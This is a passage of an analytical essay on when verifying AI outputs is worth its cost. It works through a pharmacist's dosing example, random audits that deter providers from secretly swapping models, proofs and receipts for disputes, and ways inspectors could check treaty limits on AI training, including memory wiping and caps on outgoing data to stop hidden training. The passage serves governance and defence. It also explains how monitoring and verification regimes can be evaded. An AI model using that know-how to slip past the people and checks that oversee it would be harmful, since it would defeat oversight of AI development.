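In a hypothetical example, a wrong dose would cost $500, and the pharmacist can either buy a proof of inference or recalculate the answer. Recalculating takes a minute of the pharmacist's time, worth about $1.

| | Proof of which model ran | Recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.1% that the provider substituted a model | 2% that the answer is wrong |
| Chance of detecting the problem | 99% | 99% |
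| Loss | $500 | $500 |
| Most that the check is worth | $0.495 | $9.90 |
| Price | $0.72 | $1 |
| Decision | Don't buy | Recalculate |

The table favors the proof by assuming that every substitution causes the full loss. If the substitute model gets only one in ten such questions wrong, the proof is worth at most about 5 cents. Even a proof at 6.4 cents, Solberg's estimate for a much longer request, would then cost slightly more than it is worth.

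The order of the checks also matters. A recalculation that catches 99% of wrong answers leaves a risk of 0.02%, so a second, equally good and independent recalculation is worth only about 10 cents. After the first recalculation, the proof is worth about half a cent at most, because the pharmacist would already have caught nearly every wrong answer from a substitute model.

False alarms add to the cost of verification. If a check wrongly flags 3% of good replies and each alarm costs $20 in delay, the alarms add an average of 60 cents per good reply. Late verification is also less useful, since a proof that arrives four minutes after a reply can't protect a patient who has already taken the drug the reply recommended, although it may still expose the provider.

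These calculations look more precise than they are, but people who skip them still choose how much to check. They may spend the money on whichever evidence is easiest to buy, such as a proof about the model, and never check the number used to set the dose.

### Cases that strain the rule

Often nobody knows the probability that something is wrong. The pharmacist can then turn the formula round and ask how high the risk would have to be to justify the check. For the $0.72 proof, the answer is

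$$\frac{0.72}{0.99\times 500}\approx 0.15\%.$$

The pharmacist now only has to judge whether the risk is above or below that level. It may well be above for a cheap reseller, since many resellers behaved differently from the official services in tests by Wu and colleagues. Random audits would need about 2,000 clean results to show that the risk is below 0.15%, which makes sense for a hospital with a million requests but not for one pharmacist. A few early checks can still be worth more than the formula gives, because their results also apply to later requests.

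The formula also treats the risk as fixed, but a dishonest provider will change its behaviour to suit the checks. If customers decide that a 0.1% risk doesn't justify any proofs, substitution becomes safe and the risk rises. Random checks can prevent this. Say the provider saves 1 cent on each substituted reply and loses $100 if a customer catches it. Cheating stops being profitable once customers check at least one reply in 9,900:

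$$\frac{1}{9{,}900}\times 0.99\times \$100=\$0.01.$$

At $0.72 per proof, this costs less than a hundredth of a cent per reply, so a proof can be worth buying as a deterrent even if it isn't worth buying to verify a single reply. The customer needs a contract with an enforceable penalty, and the provider must not be able to predict the checks. *VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for running models on many parties' machines, makes tasks indistinguishable so that the machines' owners can't choose which ones to perform honestly.

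A possible catastrophic loss justifies far more checking. If a hospital builds the model's formula into software that will set 100,000 doses, one mistake could cost $50 million. A 0.1% risk of that mistake justifies spending up to $49,500 on a check. But if the possible loss is large enough, this calculation will always justify another check, and its result depends on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well. The hospital should then compare the next check with other ways to spend the same money, such as starting with 100 patients or having a nurse review unusual doses. It may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a mistake that would force it to close.

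When a very large loss is possible, the hospital also gains more from a different kind of check than from repeating similar ones, because similar checks may share errors, as models do.

Evidence for a court or regulator may be worth having even when the answer is right. Say one reply in 10,000 leads to a $50,000 dispute, and a saved receipt improves the hospital's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Each receipt is then worth $1 on average, and saving it costs a fraction of a cent. The hospital has to save receipts before a dispute begins, because it can't create convincing evidence afterward.

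The court also chooses its own trust anchors. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes checking a system that one controls from checking a system that someone else runs and vouches for. The pharmacist can rely on the recalculation, but a judge hears about it from the party under suspicion.

The hospital doesn't need to buy a proof of inference for every reply. A provider can produce the proof after answering, so a contract could require it to commit to its model, keep its records, and supply a proof only if a dispute depends on which model ran. This costs much less, but it works only if the provider is still in business and still has the records.

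### Checking limits on AI development

Governments may one day agree to pause or limit the training of stronger AI models. An inspector checking compliance would want to know what a data centre's chips had been doing, and would have little reason to check whether the models' replies were true. If an approved model wrongly tells the pharmacist "80 mL/min", the error puts the patient at risk without breaching the agreement. The inspector would therefore mainly need execution evidence, which the pharmacist could largely do without.

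Anthropic suggests proofs of inference as one tool for this, and Razzaq lists a related use in which regulators ensure that companies serve only approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, separates two approaches:

- *Inference-only verification* aims to establish that the monitored chips only run permitted models. It could support a pause on all training.
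- *Training verification* checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum amount of computation. It is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

Lui doesn't reject inference-only verification but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. The warning seems sensible because governments might agree to a limit but not to a complete pause, and would then have no way to check compliance with the limit.

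Since proofs of declared work can't rule out undeclared training, inspectors would also have to count the chips and account for the computation each one could have done. Inference is also hard to separate from training, because in reinforcement learning a model generates many replies and is then trained on the ones that score well.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes ways to make hidden training impractical. One is to wipe the machines' memory every few minutes, before a company can copy out a newly trained version of a model. Another is to recompute outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the outgoing capacity could carry hidden data. For a data centre that sends out 10 gigabytes of text a day, that is at most about one megabyte. The paper estimates that either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that a workaround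 would take developers at least a year unless AI greatly sped up their research. It also estimates that the measures might take around a year to put in place.

These tools aren't ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says they are not an expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let the data centres restart. This affects the stopping rule, because a working check would preserve the value of all the computing that a shutdown would prevent.

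A treaty combines all four complications. Nobody knows how likely cheating is, a state can adapt to the checks, the loss could be catastrophic, and the evidence has to convince a rival government. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to run checks that the pharmacist should skip, but they would still have to choose which ones. Recomputing a random 1% of replies adds about 1% to the computation, but the inspectors need the weights to do it. Proving the same 1% with FlashProve would add roughly 70% and keep the weights secret.

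### How to report a result

A useful report says which claim somebody checked, which trust anchors the check relied on, and what remains unchecked. It should also explain what a failed or missing check would mean. Here are reports for two checks on the pharmacist's reply:

| | Recalculation | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Correctness under the Cockcroft–Gault formula | Publisher authentication |
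| Result | Passed: 66.7, which rounds to 67 | Passed |
| Trust anchors | The calculator, the hospital's copy of the formula and the lab's figures | The provider's public key, copied from the contract, and the Ed25519 signature scheme |
| Not checked | Whether the man's creatinine is stable; who sent the reply | Which model ran; whether 67 is right |
| If the check fails | The reply or the recalculation is wrong, or they use different formulas | The text has changed or the key is different, but the number may still be right |
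| If the check is missing | Nobody has confirmed the number | Little, unless the provider has promised to sign every reply |

Chueayen's receipt format follows this practice by listing what a valid receipt doesn't establish. Another good example is *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix real software bugs and prove the fixes correct. It states that its results depend on its axioms being sound and on the verified program matching the one that runs. It also describes the verdicts of the AI models that audited its specifications as "evidence rather than proof".

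A bare "verified" label leaves all of this out, and readers are likely to assume it covers the claim they care about most. If the label appears beside "80 mL/min" because a proof of inference passed, a busy pharmacist could easily take it to mean that 80 is correct. The fact-checking study that Zhang and colleagues cite supports this only indirectly, because it tested models' explanations rather than labels.

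OpenAI's October manuscripts show how even an accurate label can mislead. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but readers who saw "with Lean code" could assume it did.

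Keles explains that the short label "verified" used to cause less trouble because formal verification took so much work that people could assume a researcher had proved something worthwhile, and because other experts then reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what those experts can review. *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that people care about what happens in the world, which can differ from both the specification and the program. A label such as "verified not to crash on inputs under 64 MB" is longer than "verified", but it shows a hospital what it can rely on.

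Software that displays these results should distinguish "failed" from "not checked". A genuine reply can fail because its lines were re-wrapped, or go unchecked because the provider doesn't sign replies. If the software shows a red warning in both cases, users will soon learn to ignore it. The report should also give the date and the version of the checker, so that when someone finds a bug in a kernel or steals a key, the hospital can tell which results to check again.
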